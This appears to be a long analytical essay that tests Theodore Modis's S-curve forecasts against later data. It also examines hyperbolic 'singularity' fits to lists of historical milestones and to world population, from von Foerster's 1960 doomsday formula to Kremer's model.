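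*M. King Hubbert and the rise and fall of peak oil theory* (Deming, 2023) puts the total at 239 billion barrels by 2021. *U.S. Crude Oil Supply & Disposition*, a table from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), adds 13.9 billion for 2022 to 2024. Production set a record of 13.6 million barrels a day in 2025 (EIA, *U.S. crude oil production rose in 2025, setting new record*, 2026), which adds almost 5 billion more. That brought the total to about 258 billion by the end of 2025, a fifth above the implied ceiling. Companies also held 46 billion barrels of proved reserves at the end of 2024 (EIA, *U.S. proved reserves and reserves changes, 2023–24*). Added to the total at that date, these reserves would bring it to 299 billion if companies extract all of them and find nothing else.

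Shale oil pushed production above the forecast ceiling. IEEE Spectrum's *Peak Oil, a Specimen Case of Apocalypic Thinking* attributes the rise to horizontal drilling combined with hydraulic fracturing, in which crews drill sideways through a layer of rock and crack it with high-pressure fluid. Geologists had long known about much of this oil, but companies had not been able to extract it at a profit.

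Modis was following a famous precedent set by the geologist M. King Hubbert, who predicted in 1956 that US oil production would trace a bell-shaped curve. Yearly output has that shape when the running total follows an S-curve. Hubbert expected the country to produce 150 billion barrels in all, with output peaking in 1965, or at most 200 billion, with a peak in 1970. Production did peak in 1970, at 3.5 billion barrels a year, and fell to 1.8 billion by 2008, but in 2018 it passed the 1970 record. Deming calculates that production in 2019 was more than thirteen times Hubbert's main prediction for that year.

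Deming is a hostile critic of Hubbert, but the production figures are official. He also finds a warning in Hubbert's own paper. Oil output in Illinois had peaked twice, and the second peak was about four times as high as the first because prospectors had started using seismographs in 1937. Hubbert knew this and had written that production of a fuel could pass through "one or several maxima", but he modelled the whole country on Ohio, where output had peaked once and then declined. Ohio's production has since passed its old peak too.

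A forecast could fit the data closely and still make this error. Oil & Gas Journal's *Hubbert's model* points out that goodness of fit gave no reason to prefer one ceiling over another. Even with data up to 1988, long after the midpoint, curves with any ceiling from 160 to 250 billion barrels fit almost equally well.

Shale production may now be levelling off too. Chevron's chief executive, Mike Wirth, said it had "probably" reached a plateau, according to S&P Global's *US shale oil production seen to plateau, Chevron CEO says* (2026). But the EIA expects US crude output to rise to 14.2 million barrels a day in 2027, according to JPT's *US crude output hits new high in 2025* (2026). A plateau would fit Modis's view that growth comes in successive S-curves, but his forecast would still be wrong because it included only one.

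### World population

In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) forecast a ceiling of 9 billion for world population and noted that most experts, including Kurzweil, accepted that number. The 2012 chapter repeats the analysis with data from 1900 to 2009 and calls the agreement "astonishing". World population was about 8.2 billion in 2025, and the UN's 2024 projections have it passing 9 billion in the late 2030s and peaking at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s.

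Population growth has followed the shape of the forecast so far. The yearly increase peaked at about 93 million people around 1990 and has fallen to about 70 million, long after population stopped growing hyperbolically. Modis's explanation, that rising living standards give people things they would rather do than have children, is close to what many demographers believe. His ceiling is probably more than a tenth too low, partly because birth rates in sub-Saharan Africa have fallen more slowly than forecasters expected. The forecast fails only if the population passes 9 billion, so it remains undecided.

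The forecasts depended far more on the period of data used than on how well the curve fit that data. Modis's other population curve, fitted to 2,000 years of data, had a ceiling almost 200 times as high.

### Windows releases

Microsoft took longer to replace Windows XP than any earlier version of its operating system, and the next two versions lasted little more than half as long. Modis calculated from these shrinking intervals that Windows would be 69% to 80% exhausted by 2012. He placed XP at the middle of a large S-curve and expected the development of Windows to end by the late 2020s, with a lull of about twenty years.

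That symmetrical curve implied that no later version would last as long as XP. Microsoft waited 1,923 days between the general releases of XP and Vista, but 2,260 days between Windows 10 in 2015 and Windows 11 in 2021. By then the company had begun delivering new features through regular updates, so the interval between named versions no longer measured the pace of development. Counting updates instead would give much shorter intervals and a different forecast.

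The rule also conflicts with Modis's own account of how industries age, in which major changes become rarer and life cycles longer as an industry matures. In his calculation, he treats shorter life cycles as the sign of maturity. A forecaster who could use either rule could therefore read long or short intervals as evidence that Windows was nearly finished.

### Does society restrain runaway trends?

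Modis thinks society restrains dangers without planning to, and that campaigners unwittingly help it do so. If the consumer advocate Ralph Nader had not attacked unsafe cars in the 1960s, Modis writes, someone else would have. Almost any evidence would fit this idea, because every deliberate safety measure counts as part of the unplanned mechanism. His claims about the level at which society holds a danger are easier to test.

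**Road deaths.** The US death rate had long stayed near 24 a year per 100,000 people, but it began to fall about 1980 and was below 12 by 2024. Modis knew that the fall had begun, and attributed it to travellers switching from cars to aeroplanes. But the distance driven per person rose from about 6,700 miles in 1980 to about 9,600 in 2024, while deaths per mile fell by almost two-thirds. At the 1980 risk per mile, driving in 2024 would have killed about 110,000 people instead of about 39,000.

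Safer cars, seat-belt laws, campaigns against drunk driving and better emergency care explain this fall much better. The US road safety agency estimates that vehicle safety technology alone saved more than 600,000 lives between 1960 and 2012. The long plateau also has a simpler explanation. Americans drove more each year while each mile became less dangerous, and the two changes roughly cancelled out. Some economists have argued that drivers take more risks in safer cars, which would be a real balancing mechanism, but it did not stop the later decline. In Britain, where people also depend heavily on cars, the rate is about 2.4 per 100,000, so a rate of 24 was not inevitable in a motorized society.

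Modis did much better on AIDS. He forecast from data up to 1988 that AIDS would level off at 2.3% of all US deaths in the 1990s, while other forecasts ranged from pessimistic to catastrophic. Deaths of people with AIDS peaked in 1995 at about 50,000, or 2.2% of all deaths. He attributes the levelling to "subconscious collective concern", because it came before effective medicine.

The course of infections explains it without such a mechanism. New HIV infections in the US peaked at about 130,000 a year in the mid-1980s and fell to about 50,000 by the early 1990s, because the virus had already reached many of those at highest risk and others had changed their behaviour. Blood banks also began testing for the virus in 1985. Untreated HIV takes about ten years to develop into AIDS, so deaths could be expected to level off in the mid-1990s. Combination drug therapy then arrived, and deaths fell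 by almost half between 1996 and 1997. HIV now causes less than 0.2% of US deaths.

South Africa shows how much the outcome depended on what people did. Its government delayed drug treatment, and by the mid-2000s AIDS was causing more than 40% of all deaths. If societies limited the disease unconsciously, they should have stopped it long before deaths reached that level.

**Nuclear power.** Modis suggests that environmentalists opposed nuclear energy in the 1980s because it was growing too fast compared with the earlier spread of coal, oil and gas. Based on those fuels, he drew a slower rising line for nuclear energy's share of world supply and noted that the actual share was approaching it. He also thought nuclear energy was making a comeback. The world's reactors generated slightly more electricity in 2024 than in 2006, the previous record year. But their share of all electricity fell from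 more than 17% in the mid-1990s to about 9%, which does not fit a rising line.

Much of the slowdown in nuclear power had financial causes. US utilities ordered reactors between 1974 and 1978, before the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, but later cancelled all of them. Electricity demand grew much more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis than the utilities had planned for, while high interest rates and long construction times made reactors expensive. France built reactors even faster than the US relative to its size, and nuclear power supplied about three-quarters of its electricity by 1990. Fast growth alone therefore did not lead society to stop nuclear power.

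The same energy chart, drawn in 1988, showed coal declining as natural gas grew. Twenty years later, Modis acknowledged that coal had not declined as forecast. He interpreted the gap as a source of pressure on the system, which environmentalists would express. Coal still supplies more than a quarter of the world's energy.

All these trends slowed or reversed at some point, but for different reasons, often because people identified a danger and acted on it. The results also varied greatly between countries. This gives little reason to expect an automatic restraint on a new technology.

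### The record and what it implies

The table scores the forecasts by their numbers, whatever the explanation behind them.

| Trend | Modis's forecast | Outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | Less than eightfold growth from 2012 | 15-fold per die, 47-fold per package | Miss |
| End of transistor growth | Late 2020s | Slower growth, but no end yet | Undecided |
| Internet users | Ceilings of 72% (US), about 67% (EU), 33% (elsewhere) | Above 90%, above 90%, about 70% | Miss |
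| US real GDP | Growth slows steadily from 2013 | 2.4% a year, 2012–2024 | Miss |
| US real GDP per person | About 52,400 dollars in 2024 | About 53,300 dollars | Undecided |
| US GDP per person, current dollars | Ceiling of about 63,800 | About 86,000 in 2024 | Miss |
| US consumer prices | Gentle decline | Up 37%, 2012–2024 | Miss |
| Japan's GDP per person, current yen | Ceiling of about 4 million | About 4.9 million in 2024 | Miss |
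| Cumulative US crude oil | Ceiling near 215 billion barrels | About 258 billion by end of 2025 | Miss |
| World population | Ceiling of 9 billion | 8.2 billion in 2025, still rising | Undecided |
| Windows release intervals | Shorter after XP | Longer than XP for Windows 10 | Miss |
| US road deaths | Steady near 24 per 100,000 | Below 12 in 2024 | Miss |
| US AIDS deaths | Level off at 2.3% of all deaths | Peak of 2.2% in 1995 | Hit |
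| Nuclear share of energy | Slow rise | Falling share of electricity | Miss |

The fourteen tests are not independent, since three involve US output and the price forecast comes from two of the same curves. The one clear hit, the AIDS forecast, also deserves some caution. Modis made it before the event, but he chose to include it in the 2012 chapter after he knew it had succeeded.

Some trends have already passed their forecast ceilings. This fits Modis's 2007 warning that fitting programs tend to underestimate ceilings, although he judged several of these ceilings to be reliable. In oil, chips and the Internet, a new method allowed growth that could not be predicted from past data. Modis allows for new growth of this kind, but he expected long lulls before it began. He predicted a decade of slow growth for the Internet, but in that decade the share of the world's people online rose from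 about a third to about two-thirds.

S-curve forecasts worked better where something outside the data limited growth. The number of people at high risk of AIDS was limited, and no more than 100% of people can go online. A forecaster who predicts a ceiling for computing or the whole economy would need a similar limit and a reason to think no new method could raise it.

The misses weaken Modis's claim that the trends behind Kurzweil's forecast were already near their end, but they do not show that growth will speed up. A trend that passes one ceiling may be heading for a higher one, as Internet use must be, or may keep growing at a steady percentage rate. At 2.4% a year, US output doubles every 29 years and would be about 65% higher in 2045 than in 2024. Transistor counts passed Modis's limit while their growth was slowing. An economic explosion would require growth rates to rise many times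 over, and they have not risen that much in any of these series.

Extrapolating an exponential can go wrong by a much larger factor. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how the American historian Henry Adams derived a "Law of Acceleration" in 1904 from the doubling of coal output. In 1909 he predicted that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Adams believed that world coal output had doubled roughly every ten years in the 19th century. At that pace it would have grown more than 5,000-fold between 1900 and 2024, but it grew about twelvefold.

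## Turning points in history as a measure of acceleration

Transistor counts and oil output each measure one kind of growth, but Kurzweil's forecast concerns the overall pace of change. The milestones, or major turning points, on his graph run from the formation of the Milky Way to the Internet, and the gaps between them shrink from billions of years to decades. One version of the graph in *The Singularity Is Near* uses dates that Modis had collected and published a few years earlier. Modis concluded from the same dates that change would soon slow down.

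### How Modis built the list

Modis gathered 302 events from fifteen timelines of the universe, life and humanity. He plotted them in a histogram and made each cluster one milestone, dated at roughly the average date of its events. This gave him 28 milestones. The table lists eight of them.

| Milestone | Years before 2000 | Years to the next milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Big Bang | 15.5 billion | 5.5 billion |
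| First multicellular life | 1 billion | 570 million |
| Chimpanzees and humans diverge | 5.1 million | 2.9 million |
| Rock art | 35,800 | 16,600 |
| Wheel, writing | 4,907 | 2,470 |
| Steam engine, French and American revolutions | 223 | 123 |
| DNA, transistor, nuclear energy | 50 | 45 |
| Internet, human genome | 5 | unknown in 2000 |

Modis acknowledges weaknesses in his data. He considered only twelve of the timelines independent. The biochemist Paul Boyer, a Nobel laureate, sent him an undated list, so Modis added the dates himself. Another list consisted of Modis's own guesses, and one source was an assignment a biology professor posted for his class. Only the astronomer Carl Sagan's "cosmic calendar" gave dates for the whole period. Most of the other sources covered only the periods their authors specialized in.

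The grouping of events is a more serious problem. Modis's histogram has logarithmic time buckets, which cover longer spans further back in time. His milestone at 430 million years ago therefore combines the Cambrian explosion, when most major groups of animals appeared, with the first land plants, trees, insects and reptiles. These events span more than 200 million years. In the 20th century, by contrast, aeroplanes and radio belong to one milestone and the transistor to another, 50 years later. Grouping events this way would make the gaps between milestones shrink towards the present even if important events had always occurred at the same rate.

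### Change as the inverse of waiting time

To turn the dates into a measure of change, Modis reasoned that a milestone is more important if it changes more, or if more time passes before the next one. He therefore wrote

importance = change × time to the next milestone.

He then assumed that all the milestones are equally important. If I is their common importance and Δt the time to the next milestone, the change that a milestone brings is

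ΔC = I/Δt.

This formula assigns 55 times as much change to the milestone of DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy as to the milestone of the wheel and writing, because the next milestone followed after 45 years instead of 2,470. It doesn't require any measurement of how the transistor or the wheel affected people's lives. It also can't be used to calculate how much change the latest milestone brings until the next one arrives.

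The assumption of equal importance produces all of the acceleration. By the same arithmetic, the transistor's milestone brought about 120 million times as much change as the Big Bang. If we suppose instead that the Big Bang was 120 million times as important, the two brought equal change, and the dates are compatible with either assumption. Modis has since defended equal importance as a simplification because he chose only events that transformed everything after them. That makes it plausible that every milestone was very important, but it hardly supports the claim that they were equally important.

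### Two forecasts from one list

Modis plotted the change from each milestone against its number in the list and fitted two curves, an exponential and the bell-shaped curve that gives the speed of growth along an S-curve. The two curves gave very different dates for the next five milestones.

| Milestone | S-curve | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 2033 | 2009 |
| 30 | 2078 | 2015 |
| 31 | 2146 | 2018 |
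| 32 | 2270 | 2020 |
| 33 | 2515 | 2021 |

The S-curve's rate of change peaked in the mid-1990s. The S-curve fitted the past slightly better than the exponential, but Modis called this a weak argument and relied more on the forecasts. In 2012, three years after the exponential's first predicted milestone, he saw no obvious candidate for it. He thought people would have recognized one by then, because they had recognized the importance of the Internet as it spread and that of nuclear energy even earlier.

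A missing milestone counts against the exponential but does little to confirm the S-curve. If milestones kept arriving at a steady pace of one every 45 years, the next two would come in 2040 and 2085, each only seven years later than on the S-curve. The two forecasts don't differ clearly until the fourth milestone, which would come in 2175 at a steady pace and in 2270 on the S-curve. Milestones in the 21st century could therefore show that acceleration had stopped, but could hardly show that change was slowing down.

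### Why the exponential is also a hyperbola

The milestones in the exponential column crowd together so fast that, by Modis's calculation, they would arrive every six days by 2022, and infinite change would follow within a year. Growth that is exponential in time never becomes infinite at a finite date. Modis noted that his result would bring the singularity forward by about twenty years.

The explanation is that his horizontal axis counts milestones instead of years. In his exponential fit, each milestone brings 2.11 times as much change as the one before, so each interval is about 0.47 of the last. Let Δ be the present interval and r the ratio of each interval to the one before. The time left until the intervals vanish is

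T = Δ + rΔ + r²Δ + … = Δ/(1 − r).

The rate of milestones is one per interval, or 1/Δ. Substituting Δ = (1 − r)T gives

rate = [1/(1 − r)]/T.

The rate of milestones is inversely proportional to the time left, which makes it a hyperbola with a finite-time singularity. If each interval is half the last, the rate is 2 divided by the time left, so an interval of 50 years means that 100 years remain. Modis and Kurzweil can call the pattern exponential, and others can call it hyperbolic, without disagreeing about the data, because the rate grows exponentially with the number of milestones and hyperbolically with time.

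*Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2025) derives the same pattern from a theory of innovation in which new things arise by combining existing ones. The number of possible combinations grows exponentially with M, the number of existing things. If a fixed share of pairs succeeds, a smaller share of triples, and so on, the rate of innovation is proportional to e^(βM), where β is a constant. The rate then increases at a speed proportional to its own square, so its growth is hyperbolic.

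This model is reasonable for inventions, many of which combine earlier ones. But when Bellina and colleagues apply it to Modis's list, they use M for the number of milestones, and so treat the formation of the galaxy, the first flowering plants and Greek democracy as parts that can be combined with one another. The model reproduces the shape of the data but gives no separate reason to think the milestones are the right things to count.

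### Korotayev's fit

Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, gave the hyperbola an explicit date. Big history is the study of the past from the Big Bang to the present. He took the 27 milestones in the version of Modis's list that Kurzweil had used, which leaves out the Big Bang, and calculated the rate as one divided by the interval to the next milestone. The best fit was

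rate = 2.054/(2029 − t),

where t is the year. The numerator is close to 2, as it should be if the intervals roughly halve. The formula gives about one milestone per century around 1829, one per thousand years around the year 29, and one per billion years two billion years ago.

Korotayev was struck by how closely this simple formula fits. Its R², the share of the variation in the data that a curve reproduces, is 0.999. But the rates differ by a factor of more than 100 million, so even large errors barely lower R². The actual intervals range from 31% shorter than the formula gives to 54% longer. Dates picked at random, spread evenly over the same span on a logarithmic scale, would typically give an R² of about 0.97.

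The high R² is also very weak evidence for the year 2029. A hyperbola that ends in 2000 or 2045 fits the same dates with an R² that still rounds to 0.999, and one that ends in 2100 has an R² of 0.998. Moving the end by twenty years changes the time between the invention of agriculture and the end by only 0.2%, and the change is even smaller for earlier milestones. The date therefore depends almost entirely on the four or five latest milestones.

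### A second list and other dates

Korotayev had serious doubts about how Modis had chosen, described and dated his milestones. He took the pattern seriously only after finding it in a second list, by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov. Panov and Modis had worked at almost the same time, in Moscow and Geneva, without knowing of each other or sharing any sources. Panov's twenty turning points begin with the origin of life and end with the collapse of the Communist bloc in 1991. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Panov lists seven turning points and Modis ten, and few of them match. Yet the best fit to Panov's list was 1.886/(2027 − t), again with an R² of 0.999.

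Two people looking for turning points independently can thus find a similar pattern, so the pattern does not come from Modis's peculiar sources. The agreement on the date is less impressive, because both lists have turning points at 1950 and in the 1990s, and these late entries affect it most. The date also depends on who does the fitting. Panov calculated that the intervals in his list shrink by a factor of 2.67 each time and obtained 2004 from the same list.

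Bellina and colleagues refitted both lists and dated the singularity to 2058, give or take 18 years, from Modis's list and to 2016, give or take three, from Panov's. They counted Modis's dates back from 2020, but he had counted from 2000, so the date from his list should be about 2038.

| Who made the fit | Modis's list ends in | Panov's list ends in |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler of the list | about 2022 | 2004 |
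| Korotayev | 2029 | 2027 |
| Bellina and colleagues, dates corrected | 2038 | 2016 |

Some of the singularity dates had already passed when the analysts published them. Bellina and colleagues explain that the estimated date depends strongly on where the data end. In an example they cite from the study of world population, data up to Charlemagne's time would have put the singularity 300 years ahead, and data up to Napoleon's only 30.

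Modis's milestones behave similarly. If intervals halve, the time left after the latest milestone equals the interval just completed. The list up to the Renaissance then gives a date of about 2360, and the list up to the Industrial Revolution gives 2093. Ending with the physics and inventions of 1900 gives 2023, ending with the transistor gives 2000, and ending with the Internet gives 2040. If the milestones followed a perfect hyperbola, all five dates would be the same. The errors shrink as the intervals do, but the last two dates are still forty years apart, too far to distinguish 2029 from 2045 or the 2060s.

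Bellina and colleagues also argue that the singularity comes only from treating time as continuous, because a model that advances in steps never reaches infinity in a finite time. This is true if every step has the same length, such as a year. But in their forecast of future milestones, each step lasts until the next milestone and is about two-thirds as long as the one before. These steps add up to a finite length of time, which would end in about 2083 on the corrected dates.

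Grinin, Grinin and Korotayev (2022), in *The Cybernetic Revolution and Singularity*, obtained a much later date by counting only technological changes over the past 40,000 years. They divide this period into four systems of production, based on hunting and gathering, crafts and farming, trade and industry, and science and self-regulating technology. Each system passes through six phases, from its first appearance in a few places to the preparation of its successor. The relative lengths of the phases are roughly the same in every system, and Grinin and colleagues use this regularity to forecast the remaining phases.

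The rate of these changes also follows a hyperbola, with an R² of 0.99, but its singularity falls in the early 22nd century. Korotayev is an author of both studies, and his two choices of events led to dates more than seventy years apart. Some difference was to be expected, because the second study covers only technology, but the method provides no way to decide which choice is right for forecasting human affairs.

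### Does the end of the hyperbola mean a slowdown?

Korotayev reads the 2029 date as a sign of an inflection point, after which the pace of change will fall for a long time, rather than as a moment of infinitely fast change. He thinks the slowdown began some decades ago. His main evidence is that world population stopped following a similar hyperbola in the early 1970s. He also cites studies that find slower economic and technological growth in recent decades.

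The formula must break down before its infinite point, but nothing in it determines how. The rate of milestones could fall, or it could stop rising and stay high. If it levelled off at one milestone a year, there would be no mathematical singularity, but life would still change dozens of times faster than in the 20th century. Bellina and colleagues make the related objection that the date of the singularity is practically no guide to when a slowdown will begin, because their models leave out the outside limits, such as scarce resources, that would cause one.

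Grinin and colleagues expect technological progress to accelerate strongly after the 2030s and to slow down in the late 21st and early 22nd centuries. They think the world's ageing population will contribute to both changes, first by stimulating new technology and later by holding it back. If they are right about the timing, Modis could be right that this century will bring no infinite growth but wrong that the pace of change is already falling.

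Researchers who study these trends are often cautious about them. *The Singularity in Big History* warns that a trend towards a singularity does not mean one will happen, and mentions interpretations ranging from a technological singularity to a bounded S-curve to no pattern at all.

Starting from the Internet in 1995, Korotayev's formula puts the next milestones at about 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2026. Few people would name four events since then that are each as important as the invention of agriculture. A supporter could still propose gene editing for 2012 and mRNA vaccines for 2020, and the method has no rule to exclude them.

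### The view from the present

At the end of his chapter, Modis raises an objection that could undermine every curve fitted to such lists, including his own. A woman had told him that he should have counted Facebook as a milestone because it was as important as the Internet. He wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, and whether people a thousand years from now will know what Facebook or the Internet was. Modis concedes that the exponential pattern could arise solely because people remember recent events better than distant ones, in which case the acceleration would be an illusion and have nothing to do with 2045 or any other year.

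Suppose memory fades so that an event's chance of seeming important enough to list is inversely proportional to its age. An event 1,000 years ago then has a tenth of the chance of one 100 years ago, but the period from 1,000 to 10,000 years ago is ten times as long as the period from 100 to 1,000. The two effects cancel, so the list would contain about the same number of milestones from each tenfold span of time.

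Modis's list looks very much like this:

| Years before 2000 | Milestones |
|---|---|
| 100 to 1,000 | 3 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 3 |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 3 |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 4 |
| 1 million to 10 million | 2 |
| 10 million to 100 million | 3 |
| 100 million to 1 billion | 3 |
| 1 billion to 10 billion | 3 |

Fading memory therefore produces a hyperbola with its singularity near the year the list is made. Modis and Panov both worked around 2000, and a hyperbola that ends in 2000 fits Modis's dates about as well as one that ends in 2029. Panov's independent list doesn't rule out this explanation, because he looked back from about the same date.

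The choice of subject has a similar effect. The early entries are about the universe and the Earth, and later ones are about animals, then apes, then humans, and finally mostly industrial societies. Each time the subject narrows, the list takes in events that an observer of the whole universe would not notice. Modis admits that he largely ignored events elsewhere in the universe.

The acceleration may still be real. Stone tools changed very little for hundreds of thousands of years, and poor memory cannot explain this, because the tools survive. The objection applies to the regularity of the curve and to the singularity date extrapolated from it. A better test would use old lists of milestones. If a list from 1900 showed milestones crowding towards 1900, and one from 1700 showed them crowding towards 1700, we would know that much of the pattern comes from the observer's position in time.

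### How Modis revised his forecast

In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis (2020) revisited his exponential and S-curve forecasts almost twenty years later. He judged that the milestones the exponential predicted for 2008 (2009 in his 2012 table), 2015 and 2018 had not occurred, and took this as confirmation that the idea of a singularity was unnecessary. He kept the S-curve's date of 2033 for the next milestone, which he suggested might be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering.

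Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, counts AI as the latest milestone, about as important as the Internet, and expects the next one around 2050 to 2052. Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, dates the AI milestone to 2023, 28 years after the Internet. The S-curve forecast was 38 years and the exponential forecast was 14, so the S-curve came closer, but neither was accurate. Bellina and colleagues' stepwise model does better than either, putting the milestone after the Internet in 2025 once Modis's dates are corrected.

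By this time Modis had also changed the list to only 14 milestones, all from human history, beginning with the control of fire. Several dates had changed too. In the 2012 list, *Homo sapiens* appeared 555,000 years ago and people controlled fire 325,000 years ago. In the new list, the control of fire comes first, 700,000 years ago, and *Homo sapiens* appears 300,000 years ago. Some of these changes reflect better data, but a curve that depends on the intervals between milestones is sensitive to them.

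The end of the new list decides whether change is slowing down:

| Milestone | Year | Years to the next |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial Revolution | 1800 | 103 |
| Modern physics, electricity, cars, aeroplanes | 1903 | 46 |
| Nuclear energy, DNA, transistor | 1949 | 46 |
| Internet, genome sequencing | 1995 | 28 |
| AI, big data, social media | 2023 | unknown |

Modis thinks the intervals between milestones have recently been shrinking more slowly. He fitted the bell-shaped curve to the first thirteen milestones, leaving out AI because the change it brings is not yet known. The curve peaks at milestone 13.71, after the last fitted point, which is also the highest, so the decline is extrapolated from the curve's assumed shape. His parameters imply successive intervals of about 27, 35 and 57 years after AI, which would put the next milestones in about 2050, 2085 and 2142.

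Two pieces of evidence suggest that the rise is flattening, but both depend on a few debatable dates. Two intervals in a row are 46 years long, and the next is 28 years, longer than the 21 or so that the average shrinkage over the whole list would have produced. Modis's latest milestone, dated 2023, now includes big data and social media, which had spread widely long before then. If he had dated it to 2010, the last interval would be 15 years, and the list would show a sharp acceleration.

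Modis has also moved the peak. In 2012 he placed it in the mid-1990s, but number 13.71 falls roughly in 2015. He put AI at the start of the downward trend in the preprint *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Complexity*, but at the top of the curve in the 2026 paper. Since 2002 he has forecast that acceleration was about to end. If recent events always look unusually dense, we would expect the peak to stay close to the time of writing, though this pattern could also mean that the real peak is broad and hard to locate.

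Modis's 2026 paper offers one argument that does not depend on the milestones alone. According to Modis, the yearly increase in world population peaked in 1997, 23 to 25 years before the peak in change that he calculates. He suggests that a newborn needs this long to grow up and start contributing new ideas, though he does not claim to have proved the connection. Unlike the population peak, which demographers have observed, the peak in change so far exists only on a fitted curve. Even so, more people may well produce more inventions, and population figures do not depend on anyone's judgement of which events mattered.

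## Population and output once pointed to infinity

World population offers a firmer test of accelerating growth than a list of milestones. In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) of the University of Illinois found that population estimates covering 2,000 years lay close to a hyperbola. They calculated that if growth continued in the same way, the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. That day has passed, with about 8.3 billion people alive. Economists have nevertheless kept the central idea that a larger population can grow faster, and some think AI could restart a similar process.

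### The doomsday formula

Heinz von Foerster worked on cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. He and his co-authors started from the S-curve, which biologists use for fruit flies in a milk bottle because crowding slows their growth. People can communicate and cooperate against natural hazards, so von Foerster and his co-authors supposed that their growth rate might rise with their numbers instead. If N is the population, their rule is

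growth rate of N = a₀N^(1/k),

where a₀ and k are constants. The solution is

N = K/(t₀ − t)^k,

where t is the year, K is another constant and t₀ is the date at which N becomes infinite.

They fitted this formula to 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ, after removing any that seemed to be copies of others. The best fit was

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹/(2026.87 − t)^0.99,

and the estimates typically differed from it by about 7%. Because k is so close to 1, the population grows almost exactly in proportion to its own square, which is the rule for hyperbolic growth. The decimal .87 corresponds to 13 November, but the margin of error was five and a half years, so the exact day was a joke. It was also von Foerster's birthday, according to Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth’s Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026).

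For the start of 2020, the formula gives 26.6 billion people, which is 179 billion divided by 6.74 (6.87 to the power 0.99). For the middle of that year, it gives 28.6 billion. The table compares the formula's mid-year values with UN estimates.

| Year | Formula, billions | Actual, billions | Growth rate in formula | Actual growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 | 3.2 | 3.5 | 1.7% | 2.1% |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 1.9% | 1.8% |
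| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 3.8% | 1.3% |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 | 16% | 0.9% |
| 2026 | 480 | 8.3 | 268% | 0.8% |

According to Nautilus, the economist Javier Birchenall found that the formula beat conventional projections in the 1960s and 1970s, when demographers repeatedly underestimated the population. The population fell below the formula's predictions only around 1993, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026).

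The growth rate had fallen below the formula's about twenty years before the total did. Population grew unusually fast in the 1960s because death rates in poorer countries had dropped well before birth rates did. This pushed the total so far above the formula's prediction that it stayed above until the 1990s. Someone who checked only the total would have thought the forecast was on course long after the acceleration had ended.

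### More people, more ideas

Von Foerster and his co-authors said little about how cooperation speeds up growth. The economist Michael Kremer proposed a mechanism in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). A larger population contains more potential inventors, and everyone can use an invention without using it up. Better technology produces more food and other goods, which support more people, who come up with more ideas.

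Let Y be output, p the population and A the level of technology. If the amount of land is fixed, a simple version of Kremer's model is

Y = Apᵅ,

where α is between 0 and 1, so that each additional worker adds less than the one before. Output per person is then Apᵅ⁻¹. Kremer followed the economist Thomas Malthus in assuming that people have more surviving children whenever output per person rises above subsistence, until it falls back to that level. If m is the subsistence level, the population that technology can support is

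p = (A/m)^(1/(1 − α)).

With α at one-half, for example, technology that is 1% better supports about 2% more people.

Kremer also assumed that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many people there are. The growth rate of technology is then gp, where g is a constant. Putting the two assumptions together gives

dp/dt = [g/(1 − α)]p².

This is hyperbolic growth again, but now it follows from assumptions about inventions and births that researchers can examine separately.

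Kremer tested the model on population estimates going back a million years. In two of his fits, the growth rate was proportional to population to the power 1.03 in one and 1.22 in the other, according to Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*. The model predicts a power of exactly 1.

He also compared regions that rising seas had cut off from one another after the last ice age. By about 1500, Europe, Asia and Africa together formed the most populous region and had the most advanced technology. The Americas came next, followed by Australia and then Tasmania, while the people of tiny Flinders Island had died out. The model predicts this order, but five regions are a small sample, and they also differed in climate and in the plants and animals available for farming.

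The assumption that everyone is equally likely to invent something is too simple. Ancient Greece, Song-dynasty China and 18th-century Britain produced far more inventions than their share of the world's population would suggest. The model could still be roughly right over thousands of years if such bursts average out, but it is a poor guide to any particular century.

### How falling birth rates broke the loop

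Kremer's feedback loop works only if more output leads to more people. During the 19th century, output in the richest countries began to grow faster than population, so incomes rose well above subsistence. People then had fewer children as they became richer. Demographers call the change from high birth and death rates to low ones the demographic transition. In one explanation Roodman describes, better technology made education more valuable, so parents had fewer children and spent more on each.

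In a 2021 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson dates the break to about 1880. Technology could still increase output after that, but higher output no longer produced more potential inventors. If Kremer's mechanism is right, growth should have stopped accelerating soon afterwards. It did in the richest economies, where output per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1900.

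The world as a whole followed later, with women having an average of 5.0 children in the early 1950s, 2.5 in the late 2010s and about 2.2 now. Roodman, in an article for Open Philanthropy, puts the peak in population growth at 2.1% a year in 1968. In Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen places the peak in the early 1960s. Either way, the growth rate had stopped rising within a decade of von Foerster's forecast.

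World output grew fastest at around the same time. By the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates, it rose by almost 5% a year between 1950 and 1973, and has risen by a little over 3% a year since. Growth was that fast partly because Western Europe and Japan were rebuilding after the war and adopting technology that the United States already used, so the peak rate probably overstates how fast the world could have kept growing.

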